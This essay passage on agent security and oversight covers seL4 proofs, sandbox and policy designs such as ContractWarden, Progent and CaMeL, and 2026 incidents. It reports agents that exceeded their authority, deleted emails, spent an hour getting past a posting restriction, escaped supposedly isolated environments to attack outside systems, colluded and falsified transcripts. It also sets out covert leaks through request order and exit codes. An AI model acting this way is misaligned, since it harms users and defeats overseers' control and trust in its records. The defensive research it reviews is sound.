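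Unproved parts of the kernel have had faults. The seL4 release notes for version 16.0.0 (July 2026) describe a possible crash in cache management on older Arm processors, one of the areas that the original proof had assumed to be correct. The same version added a correctness proof for a configuration that gives programs finer control over processor time. According to the seL4 Foundation's *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel*, developers have since audited the parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover. Reviewers can use the written list of assumptions to decide where to look for remaining faults.

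### What people still have to understand

A proof changes what a person has to read in order to trust the kernel.

| Part | Size in the original project | Does somebody still have to understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verified C code | 7,500 lines | No |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | No, because a program checks it |
| Unverified start-up and assembly code | 1,800 lines | Yes |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | Yes, or the security properties proved about it |
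| Other assumptions | A short list | Yes |
| Proof checker | A small program | Yes |

Machine checking saves people a lot of work on the proof, since nobody needs to follow its 200,000 lines of argument. Isabelle can export its proofs for a separate, simpler program to check. That program is a small trusted core, and many projects can share the work of examining it.

The saving on the kernel itself is smaller. Klein and colleagues say that the abstract specification is one third the size of the C code when both are in the same notation. It is also easier to reason about, because it describes what the kernel does but not how. But few of the people who rely on seL4 could read 4,900 lines of formal logic, and most will trust that experts have read them.

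A company running the office assistant on seL4 would also need to understand what the proved properties cover. Those properties would prevent a hijacked assistant from altering another program's memory without permission. But the kernel doesn't represent concepts like "outsider" or "confidential file", so it can't stop the assistant from misusing access it legitimately has.

### A correct program that leaks a secret

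Klein and colleagues mention a cynic's objection that a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as its specification. Trustworthy Systems similarly warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The obvious danger is that a specification leaves something out, as when a rule about confidential files doesn't cover web requests. A specification can also permit harm through a phrase that looks innocent.

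Suppose the company wants a small program to check a supplier's prices each morning. The program also has access to the file store. Its specification reads:

*Each morning, fetch each of the supplier's five price pages exactly once, in any order, and fetch nothing else.*

A programmer writes code that picks the order of each morning's five page requests to the supplier's server according to the next character of a password in the file store. Five pages have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, enough to give each letter and digit its own. The server records the order of the requests, so someone at the supplier who knows which order stands for which character can read a 20-character password after 20 mornings.

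The program meets its specification, and a proof of this would be valid. A reviewer who checked the web addresses would also find nothing strange. The fault is in the words "in any order", which most readers would take to mean that the order doesn't matter.

Klein and colleagues give a shorter example, in which a specification allows a program to set a public value to either 0 or 1, and the program chooses according to a secret. They faced this problem with seL4, because its abstract specification left many choices open. They wrote a second version of the specification that removed every choice whose result a program could observe. Writing it and repairing the proofs took 18.5 person-months, almost as long as the confidentiality proofs.

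The company could correct its specification by requiring a fixed order. It can't do the same for the office assistant without removing much of what makes an agent useful. Whenever the assistant knows a secret and can make a choice that an outsider sees, the choice could carry information about the secret. A company may accept slow leaks and concentrate on stopping fast ones.

### Proofs written by AI

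Formal proofs suit AI models because a program can check them, whereas a person reviewing AI-written code has to decide whether it is correct. The proof checker rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it or how persuasive it looks. People still have to check that the model hasn't changed the theorem or added an assumption, since proof tools usually let authors assume a step without proving it.

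Researchers have tested this on seL4's own theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) showed language models failing on a typical seL4 theorem, even after several attempts to fix their mistakes using the checker's error messages. In the paper's alternative method, a specially trained model suggests one step at a time, and ordinary software repairs faulty steps by fixed rules. Wizwand's *Automated Theorem Proving on seL4* (2026), a page of collected benchmark results, lists a success rate of 77.6% for what appears to be this method and 40.3% for Sledgehammer, an older tool that doesn't use a language model.

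General-purpose models have also become good at this work. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested them on proofs about systems software written in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 87% of the 460 tasks whose original proofs used helper lemmas (smaller results proved along the way), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 57%. An older model, o4-mini, succeeded on only 20% of the full benchmark, using a proof-writing system that had helped other models exceed 70% on an easier benchmark. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the rates are probably higher now.

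These rates don't mean that AI could have done most of the work on seL4, because people had already written the specifications and stated the theorems. In the first stage of the seL4 proof, about 80% of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that every kernel operation must preserve. The team had to discover the right invariants as well as prove them, and eventually had more than 150. A success rate also counts a short, easy theorem the same as a long, difficult one.

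The cost is less clear. *VeruSAGE-Bench* calls the cost of leading models a concern. The most useful figure to compare with seL4's $362 per line would be the full cost of a new verified system, including the time people spend on its specification.

Some researchers expect the method to spread far beyond kernels. Computer scientist Ilya Sergey co-founded &Truth, a company that launched publicly in October 2026 and aims "to specify and prove all the world's software correct and secure". Writing the specifications may be harder than proving that the software meets them.

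### Whether cheaper proofs allow larger cores

Anderson wanted a small monitor because people had to analyse it. If AI can write the proofs cheaply, a company could verify a much larger core, perhaps including the software that handles email, files and web requests. The guarantee would then cover things the company cares about directly, instead of only memory and messages between programs.

The specification would grow too. At seL4's ratio of 4,900 lines of specification to 8,700 lines of C, a core of 300,000 lines would need a specification of about 170,000 lines. Nobody could read all of it carefully enough to notice a phrase like "in any order". The company could prove that its software matched the specification, but the proof would be much less useful because no one would understand the specification.

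People may not need to read the whole specification, though. seL4's users can rely on the integrity theorem by checking a diagram and a short list of conditions, and a larger core could have similar theorems. A company might want a proof that no text from a confidential file leaves the company unless a named person has approved it. That property takes one sentence to state, however large the core is. But somebody must define "text from a confidential file" precisely, because a definition that covered only exact copies would let the assistant send a summary or a translation.

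Short theorems work best when the policy is simple. A company can easily state that payroll data must stay inside the company. It is much harder to write a rule that lets the assistant send a supplier whatever information is reasonable for negotiating a price, because a proof requires a precise definition of "reasonable". If the company writes hundreds of rules to define the word, reviewers again have to read a long document.

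Faster proofs could also help people explore a specification that is too long to read. Klein and colleagues recommend testing a specification by proving that it has further properties its users want. Each of these proofs once took months. If a model could attempt one in minutes, a reviewer could ask whether the assistant can ever send a payroll file to an outsider, and get back either a proof that it can't or a sequence of steps by which it can. Sometimes the model would find neither, and the reviewer would have to treat the question as open.

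A reviewer working this way needs to know which questions to ask. People who overlooked the negative number of days in the holiday code might not have thought to ask for a proof about it either. AI models could help by suggesting questions as well as answering them.

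## Boundaries for AI agents that a person can read

Few people will read a specification of several thousand lines, so several groups working on agent security have tried to make the part that people read very short. They treat the AI model as untrusted, much as Anderson's panel treated users in 1972, and put software around it that checks its actions. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a design that relies on the kernel's record of what an agent did and treats the agent itself as untrusted. The reviewer then needs to know what the boundary permits, but not how the model reasons or what it might try.

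These designs differ widely in how much a reader needs to know. An office manager could read some of the boundaries in a minute, but others are computer programs, which take programming knowledge to understand.

### ContractWarden's three settings

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, describe one of the shortest. A person lists the files and folders worth protecting on a Linux machine, which the system calls assets, and gives each one a value for the task at hand:

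- **allow** adds no restriction;
- **deny** stops the agent from opening, changing, renaming or deleting the asset;
- **no_egress** lets the agent read the asset, but any program that has read it can no longer use the network.

The completed list is the contract. An AI model may suggest values, but a person must confirm each one, and the software rejects a contract that leaves out a declared asset or lists it twice. The operating system does not let the agent's program run until the contract is in place.

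The difficult value to enforce is no_egress, because an agent could read a file with one program and send its contents with another. ContractWarden therefore attaches a state ⟨L, E⟩ to every program and file it tracks. L records which tasks' rules apply. E is 1 if the holder may not use the network and 0 if it may. When a program starts another program, or reads or writes a file, the system joins the two states:

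⟨L₁, E₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨L₂, E₂⟩ = ⟨L₁ ∨ L₂, E₁ ∨ E₂⟩

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the result is 1 wherever either input is 1. Suppose the customer records are set to no_egress, and the agent tries to get them out through a notes file.

| Event | E of first program | E of notes file | E of second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First program reads the customer records | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First program writes the notes file | 1 | 1 | 0 |
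| Second program reads the notes file | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second program tries to send an email | 1 | 1 | 1, so the system refuses |

The restriction applied to the second program even though that program never touched the customer records. Nothing the agent runs can change a 1 back into a 0. The system checks each attempt to send data as well as each new connection, so the agent can't get around the restriction by connecting first and reading the file afterwards.

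This cautious rule restricts any file to which a restricted program could have written something secret, even if it didn't, so some harmless files are restricted too.

### Tests, cost and gaps

Cui and colleagues ran 19 security tests 30 times each, and all 570 runs gave the expected result. The repetition is good evidence that the protection doesn't fail intermittently because of timing. It provides no evidence about attack routes outside the 19 tests, which the researchers derived from their own account of the threats.

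The researchers measured how much ContractWarden slowed three workloads that do little except open and read files. It made them 12.0% to 12.9% slower on a virtual machine and 35.8% to 61.5% slower on a physical one. The physical machine was much faster to begin with, so a similar amount of extra work took up a larger share of its time. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down less, but the researchers have not yet tested realistic agents.

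The guarantee doesn't cover undeclared assets, some ways for programs to communicate, or a machine on which the attacker has full administrator rights. It also doesn't cover indirect flows of information, which could matter for a capable agent. One of the 19 tests confirms that when a restricted program finishes, the program that started it, called its parent, stays unrestricted. On Linux, the finishing program also returns a number from 0 to 255 to its parent. An agent could run a small program that reads one character of the customer records and returns it as that number, then repeat this for each remaining character. The unrestricted parent could collect the characters and send them out.

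### A contract for the office assistant

Suppose the company's file store is on the machine that runs the office assistant. The IT reviewer might confirm this contract:

| Asset | Value |
|---|---|
| Price lists | allow |
| Customer records | no_egress |
| Payroll | deny |

The reviewer can read this without knowing that a web address can carry data. Email and web requests both use the network, so the second line blocks both for the customer records. It would also block the earlier trick of leaking a password through the order of web requests, if the password file had the same value. If the company gives the assistant a shell, the contract doesn't get longer or change its meaning. Apart from the indirect flows, its meaning doesn't depend on how clever the assistant is.

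The contract depends on its list being complete. This one omits the inbox, which ContractWarden could protect only if the messages were files on the same machine. Two of the assistant's four leaks therefore remain open, and a reviewer who had forgotten about the inbox would not notice the omission from reading the three lines. The contract is easy to read, but writing a complete one still requires someone who has surveyed the action surface.

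Many readers would not realise that the second line also cuts an assistant off from its own model once it has read the customer records, unless the model runs locally. Most agents send what they read to a model on another company's servers, and the prototype cannot make exceptions for particular destinations. The assistant could still write a program that analysed the records without showing it the results. A reviewer who expected it to read the records and carry on working would have a restricting or augmenting mismatch of the kind Heymann and Degani describe, even though every word of the contract is clear.

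### Rules for individual tool calls

Other designs can express finer distinctions, and their readers need to know more.

| Design | What a person has to understand |
|---|---|
| ContractWarden | The list of assets and three values |
| Progent | Rules about tools and the details of each call |
| CaMeL | A plan written as code, and policies on where data may go |
| Rule of Two | Three yes-or-no questions about the agent |
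| AgentKernel | Three connections that carry everything the agent does, and the policies applied there |

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules that each name a tool and set conditions on its use. For a request to compare sales figures with a supplier's prices, the office assistant's rules might be:

- allow reading a file when it is last quarter's sales report;
- allow fetching a web page when the address is exactly that of the supplier's price list;
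- allow sending email when the recipient is one named colleague.

Progent blocks any tool call that no rule allows. Its rules can allow sending to one particular colleague only, which ContractWarden's contract cannot do. But a person reading the rules has to understand each tool's inputs. For example, if the second rule allowed any web address on the supplier's site, the agent could still leak the sales figures by including them in the address.

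Writing such rules for every request would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then compares the old and new rules. The new rules take effect automatically unless they allow a call that the old ones didn't, in which case a person has to approve them. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of changes needed approval, which is much less work than answering a permission prompt for every action.

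Progent was tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the text an agent reads. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These results assume a careless user who approves every expansion of the rules. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, but the Claude Code experiment suggests that many users would be less careful.

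Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs. If the supplier's page contains false prices, the assistant will send them to the colleague even though every rule works as intended.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates the agent's plan from the text that strangers can write. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's two models. One sees the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. The other, which has no tools, reads emails and web pages and extracts the facts the plan needs. Malicious text on the supplier's page could therefore change the price in the assistant's summary but couldn't add a step that emails the payroll to a stranger.

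CaMeL also tags each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, policies written in Python check these tags to allow or block the call. For example, a policy might block an email that would send a file to anyone not on the file's list of permitted readers.

To check all this, a person would have to read the program and the policies. Nikolaou and colleagues reduce that work by translating the plan into a state machine and searching it before anything runs, as Rushby did with his autopilot. A security team could require approval before any computer is cut off from the network. If some path through the plan breaks this rule, the search returns that path, and the planning model tries to repair the plan. The reviewer then needs to understand the rule but not the whole plan. However, the search can also reject safe plans because it simplifies loops.

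Plans get longer when an agent controls a whole computer by clicking and typing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) attributes much of the overhead of using CaMeL this way to plans that must cover every situation the agent may meet on the screen. Plans this long are hard for a person to check.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) proposes a rule that is easier to state. The agent must choose all its outward actions before it reads any results, and each action may only affect people, amounts, objects or addresses that the user named in the request. If the employee asks the assistant to email Dana, it can't email anyone else. The rule doesn't restrict the text of the message, so the assistant could still send Dana the wrong information.

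They compared several designs on AgentDojo with 15 freely available models, 13 of them small enough to have 12 billion parameters or fewer.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Text processed per task (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.9% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
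| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

The two designs that stopped nearly everything also lost about half of the ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff in a separate comparison, where CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent let through 24 attacks and completed 59. Both comparisons come from researchers who were promoting a rival design and had to adapt the other designs' software to their own tests.

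The results for CaMeL look much worse than its early reputation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarised the original findings as showing that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks with "comparable task performance". The choice of model probably explains much of the gap, because CaMeL needs a model that can write a working program. With one of the small models, 68% of attempts failed to produce one. Progent also depends on the model, since a model writes its rules, and a reviewer who never reads those rules is trusting the model to set its own limits. Xu and colleagues found that attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models, and that within two model families more attacks got through on the larger models.

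### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) asks for the least reading. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes input that an attacker could have written;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by some other reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's warning about dangerous combinations of tools and extends it to agents that can change things as well as send data out.

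The office assistant has all three properties. The company could remove the first by letting the assistant read only messages and pages from trusted sources, or the second by cutting off its access to the inbox and the file store. It could remove the third by allowing email only to trusted recipients and web requests only to addresses from trusted sources. Meta applies the restriction on web requests in its example of a travel assistant, which may not visit addresses it has constructed itself. The three questions are short, but answering them correctly takes some of the knowledge that the table of sources and channels requires.

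Meta gives no measurements of how many attacks the rule prevents or how much useful work it blocks. The rule also addresses only attacks through malicious text. It allows an agent that reads only trusted text to access private data and send it out by any means, and it does not protect against that agent's mistakes. If an agent needs all three properties, protection may depend on a person approving its actions, and Meta warns that users may approve them blindly.

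### Whether every action meets the boundary

A readable rule is worth little if some actions bypass the software that enforces it. Agents make it hard to meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every access, because they can act through so many programs.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make this manageable in *AgentKernel* by giving the agent exactly three connections to the world: one to the AI model, one to tools and one to stored data. To find out whether the agent can avoid the checks, an auditor can look for a fourth connection, which might come from a password the agent can find or a folder it can open directly. The researchers say that any such route makes the checking incomplete.

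Three connections don't make the whole system easy to understand. Zou and colleagues explicitly do not claim a small trusted computing base. An identity registry, filters for incoming text, rules for the agent's memory and checks on its tools sit behind the connections, and some of these use language models. A reviewer can see from the design where to look, but would still need to know which policies apply there. The researchers support the design with a security argument rather than measured rates of attack or completed work, so nobody can yet compare it with Progent or CaMeL on either measure.

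*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) shows how easily a builder can be wrong about complete mediation. Son put the checks inside an experimental operating system because an agent can bypass checks that run inside its own program. A script of about ten lines can skip them or replace them with a function that approves everything. The paper's first version claimed that the system checked all 123 paths from an agent to the rest of the machine.

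In July 2026, Son withdrew that claim after building a new test that listed the paths one by one. It found 59, of which the system checked 43. Another ten needed no check because they only read harmless information or touched nothing the system protects. The remaining six, including the operations for fetching data and sending messages, could reach protected resources unchecked. Son says the checks cover all of the agent's tools and all of the functions its sandbox provides, and that the six gaps are among the requests ordinary programs make directly to the operating system.

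Someone who read only the rules could not have noticed the six missing checks. Son found them by listing every path, which was possible because Son had built the system. A company that buys an agent product would need the supplier or an independent tester to list the paths, and to list them again when the product changed.

Even with full coverage, people couldn't have read this boundary, because its most important check is a language model's judgement of whether an action is dangerous. On 101 sample tool calls, the system blocked 30 of the 37 dangerous ones and 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the model's judgement, it blocked only 10 of the dangerous ones. As with the automated reviewers in coding agents, people get a measured success rate rather than a rule they can read.

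### Instructed and enforced limits

Many people set limits by telling the agent what they want. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how well this works. They developed 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum, but hasn't authorised it to post there. The researchers deliberately left the unauthorised action possible in the test environment, but every task could be completed without it.

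Four models ran the tasks at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. This rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations and was unrelated to how many tasks an agent completed. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% compared with 19.3%).

The researchers built the tasks around situations that had led agents astray, so the rate doesn't mean that agents overstep in a fifth of everyday tasks. It could also understate how often agents overstepped in these tasks, because it counts only the unauthorised actions that the researchers had specified in advance.

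In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than in response to malicious text (17.6%). Defences that focus on malicious text may therefore miss many cases of overstepping. CaMeL prevents outsiders from changing the plan, but the model that writes the plan could still include a step the user never authorised. ContractWarden blocks a forbidden action regardless of what led the agent to attempt it.

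Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues controlled for the model, the software and the type of task. Asking may reduce overstepping, or some tasks may have limits that are easier to notice, which would lead agents to ask more and overstep less.

An agent can also lose an instruction. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for approval before acting. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, the instruction apparently dropped out when the software condensed the agent's history, and the agent began deleting messages. If the agent had only had permission to read the inbox, it could not have deleted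 anything, even after losing the instruction.

Ordinary login details don't provide this kind of limit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. Yue's agent needed access to her email to do its job, and that access evidently let it delete messages.

Some of the 286 tasks would be easy to turn into enforced limits, for example by letting the agent read the forum but not post. Others depend on what the user meant, which can't be written as a permission setting. Zhang and colleagues did not test any enforced boundaries, so it's unknown how much of the 19.2% a short enforced boundary would have prevented.

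### The trade between readability and usefulness

The main objection to all these designs is that a boundary tight enough to read may forbid the work the agent is for, and loosening it to allow that work may permit the harm it was meant to prevent. For example, the employee wants the office assistant to do an ordinary job, sending a colleague a summary of the sales figures. If the contract sets the figures to no_egress, the assistant can't send the summary, but if it sets them to allow, the assistant can send them to anyone. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about sandboxes, where a hijacked agent with permission to send email can put stolen data in a plausible message.

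Adding a fourth value meaning "colleagues only" would fix this case, and the contract would still fit on a few lines. Heymann and Degani did something similar when they found that a driver needed five groups of gears instead of three. But a real company would soon want other exceptions, for suppliers, auditors and customers, and at some point people would stop reading the contract carefully. Nobody knows where that point is for agent contracts. Cui and colleagues ran no user study, and say one is needed to find out how long people take to set the values and how good their contracts are.

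A company could also write a separate boundary for each task. Shi and colleagues point out that a policy broad enough for every task is too broad to stop attacks, and that a policy written for one task is too narrow to use for others. Three rules are enough for the sales summary because they don't need to cover next week's work. But a person or a model has to write a new boundary every time. If people approve these boundaries the way they approve permission prompts, they won't read the rules, even though they could understand them.

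The measured losses may also overstate how much the boundaries themselves reduce performance. Xu and colleagues found that in 43% of CapLite's failures on ordinary tasks, the small model had left a necessary action out of its plan. Only 8% to 12% of the failures involved a request for the user to confirm a detail, which the test counted as a failure because nobody was there to answer. An employee could often have answered in seconds. However, CapLite's plans can't repeat a step for each item in a list or change according to what the agent finds, and a better model wouldn't remove those limits.

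*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of CaMeL for groups of agents and found that the resulting loss of usefulness tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest. If that holds more widely, companies will be able to use tighter boundaries than the results for small models suggest.

Dividing the work among several agents is another way to keep each boundary simple. One agent could read strangers' text without access to secrets, while another handled the secrets and never saw that text. The weak point is the messages between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent searched a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. CaMeL protected each agent separately. An attacker's instruction in the database reached the messaging agent inside a summary. The agent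 treated the whole summary as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. The attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels.

The simplest way to handle the sales summary may be for the assistant to write it and the employee to send it. The employee would check one finished message, in ordinary language, on a subject they know. ContractWarden doesn't yet support this, because the restriction on the sales figures would pass to the summary and could then cut off network access for the program that opened it. Cui and colleagues leave a trusted way to lift the restriction to future work.

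Having a person approve what an agent sends out is less practical when the agent works overnight or sends hundreds of messages a day. Meta concedes that some of the most sought-after uses will be hard to fit within its rule, including background work in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. For those uses, it is looking into having other AI agents supervise.

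## What happens as agents become more capable

Having AI agents supervise other agents, as Meta is considering, would let companies run far more agents than people could follow. How much people would still understand depends on how the agents change. An agent can gain tools, take more actions, work alongside more agents, or become more skilful with the tools it already has. These changes often come in the same product update, but they weaken different parts of a reviewer's understanding.

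Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, object to calling all such changes "autonomy". They distinguish between choosing actions better, having access to more kinds of action, and having better assurance, which means more reliable authorisation, checking, containment and recovery. The work they reviewed often documented the first two more directly than assurance. Their review covers representative examples rather than the whole field, so it can't show how fast the gap is growing.

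### More tools

When an agent gains tools, the reviewer's understanding of how the tools combine goes out of date first. Suppose the office assistant now has ten private sources and ten outward channels, so data can leave by 100 routes. If the company adds one more tool that is both a source and a channel, as the calendar was, the total rises to 121. Whoever approves that tool has 21 new routes to check, but will probably think only about the tool itself.

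When an agent gains new tools, everything the reviewer knew about the older ones is still true. Somebody has to add each tool, which gives the company an obvious time to update the map, and a program can recompute the table. Growth in tools is therefore the easiest kind of growth to keep up with, even though the number of public tools has risen 36-fold in little over a year.

Understanding what an agent can do gets harder when the agent gains tools that no person decided to add. The companion report on agents to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) warns that current practice treats tools as a fixed attack surface, and that agents which improve themselves will need assessments that allow for constant change.

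### More actions and more agents at once

Suppose the company runs ten copies of the assistant, each taking an action every ten seconds, and the reviewer needs 30 seconds to check an action. In eight hours the reviewer can check 960 actions while the assistants take 28,800, so the reviewer sees about 3% of them. If d is the time between one agent's actions, n the number of agents and t the time needed to check an action, the share a reviewer can check is

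d / (n × t)

up to a maximum of 100%. The length of the day cancels out, so a longer shift doesn't raise the share if the agents keep working too.

| Agents | Time between one agent's actions | Actions in eight hours | Share one reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 seconds | 480 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 seconds | 2,880 | 33% |
| 10 | 10 seconds | 28,800 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 288,000 | 0.3% |

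At this point the reviewer first loses track of what has happened. A reviewer who understands every tool perfectly could still miss a leak, because spotting it requires connecting two events in the log. If the reviewer of ten assistants picks actions to check at random, the chance of seeing both events is about one in 900.

Instead of picking actions at random, a sensible reviewer could check only those that need to go beyond the sandbox. These made up only 7.2% of the coding actions in OpenAI's illustrative sample. At that rate, 28,800 actions would still produce about 2,070 requests, more than twice what one person could check even without taking breaks or getting tired.

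Bengio and colleagues accept that approving each action becomes "impossible for humans" as agents take longer chains of actions. They recommend structured decisions at defined intervention points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They also recommend monitoring, batch review and help from AI. They cite a Singapore government framework that lists four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

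This is a reasonable way to use 960 checks, but whoever chooses the intervention points must already know which actions matter. Fetching a web page looks trivial and reversible, so a designer who overlooked that data can leak through web addresses would not put an intervention point there.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. But people can learn little from a good record about what an agent can do, and the record may no longer apply after the company changes the model.

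*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a philosophical account of oversight when there are no discrete decision points. (Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, who co-wrote it, also worked on the earlier papers about epistemic access.) Its main example, which is similar to the office assistant, is a "Secretary Agent" that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group, answering some, declining others and arranging meetings. She loses the benefit of having an agent if she approves each action, but if she reviews only overall patterns, she may not discover a harm until it has built up from many small steps.

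They propose that she oversee the agent largely in advance, by writing a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. For example, she might find that the agent told a journalist about unpublished work and add a rule about confidentiality.

Baum and colleagues list four ways this can fail: the agenda may be badly specified, the system may translate it wrongly, the agent may not comply, or the inspection may miss something. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how well people write agendas. The approach has the advantage of moving the reviewer's effort to a time when there is less pressure. But writing a good agenda takes some knowledge of what the agent could do, and inspecting its work afterwards is subject to the same limit of 960 actions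 a day.

### More skill with the same tools

A company can replace the model behind its assistant without changing any tools or permissions. The new model may achieve things the old one never did, perhaps by writing an email so persuasive that a colleague changes a payment on its behalf. But an IT reviewer who opens the settings page sees the same four tools and has no reason to revise their understanding of what the assistant can do.

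An agent's permissions limit what it can do, however capable it is. A given model can do only some of what its permissions allow, and a better model can do more. A reviewer who assumes the agent can do anything its permissions allow ("anything this account can read could be sent anywhere this machine can connect") doesn't need to revise that assumption when the model improves. Beliefs about what is too difficult for the agent fail first, such as the belief that it will give up when the system refuses a request.

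OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models that met a restriction would stop and return to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was attempting a public benchmark and was told to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service. It worked for an hour to get past a restriction and then published the results on a public site, as the benchmark's instructions told participants to do. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

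An agent can become much more likely to get past a boundary by making more attempts. Suppose the boundary has a gap, and each attempt has a 1% chance of finding it. An agent that stops after ten attempts has about a 10% chance of getting through, while one that makes 500 attempts has about a 99% chance. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts aren't, and persistence doesn't help if the boundary has no gap. But a reviewer who had only watched agents stop after ten attempts could easily conclude that the boundary was sound.

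OpenAI also found that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Its tests before deployment had missed these behaviours. The company paused access to the model, then restored it with a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity, but does not report what share the safeguards caught.

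### Environments that people wrongly believed were isolated

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had reached outside companies' systems during security tests. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the OpenAI case for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Together they reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, so knowing what one agent could do would have been little help in predicting what the group could do.

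In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In both cases the overseers' mental model was short and clear but wrong, because the environment was not isolated as they believed. They could have studied the agents' tools closely without finding the mistake, because it concerned the environment. The agents' skill explains only part of what happened, since Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Still, its models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run, and a weaker model might not have got far with the same open connection.

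Models may become less likely to cause harm as they become more capable, if an improvement Anthropic measured in a simulation also holds outside simulations. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

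Wijk and colleagues also had far too much to read, with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. At 30 seconds each, the messages and files alone would take one person about 73 eight-hour days. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, so even a person who read every record could not have trusted all of them.

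### OpenAI's changes after the incidents

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company now contains and monitors its models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the July attack showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, and most other uses.

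According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same document, another research model gained limited internet access on 20 September. Monitoring detected the access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and uses its strongest models to continually test the containment.

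OpenAI has also built a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch. If the system fails, output from frontier research jobs stops.

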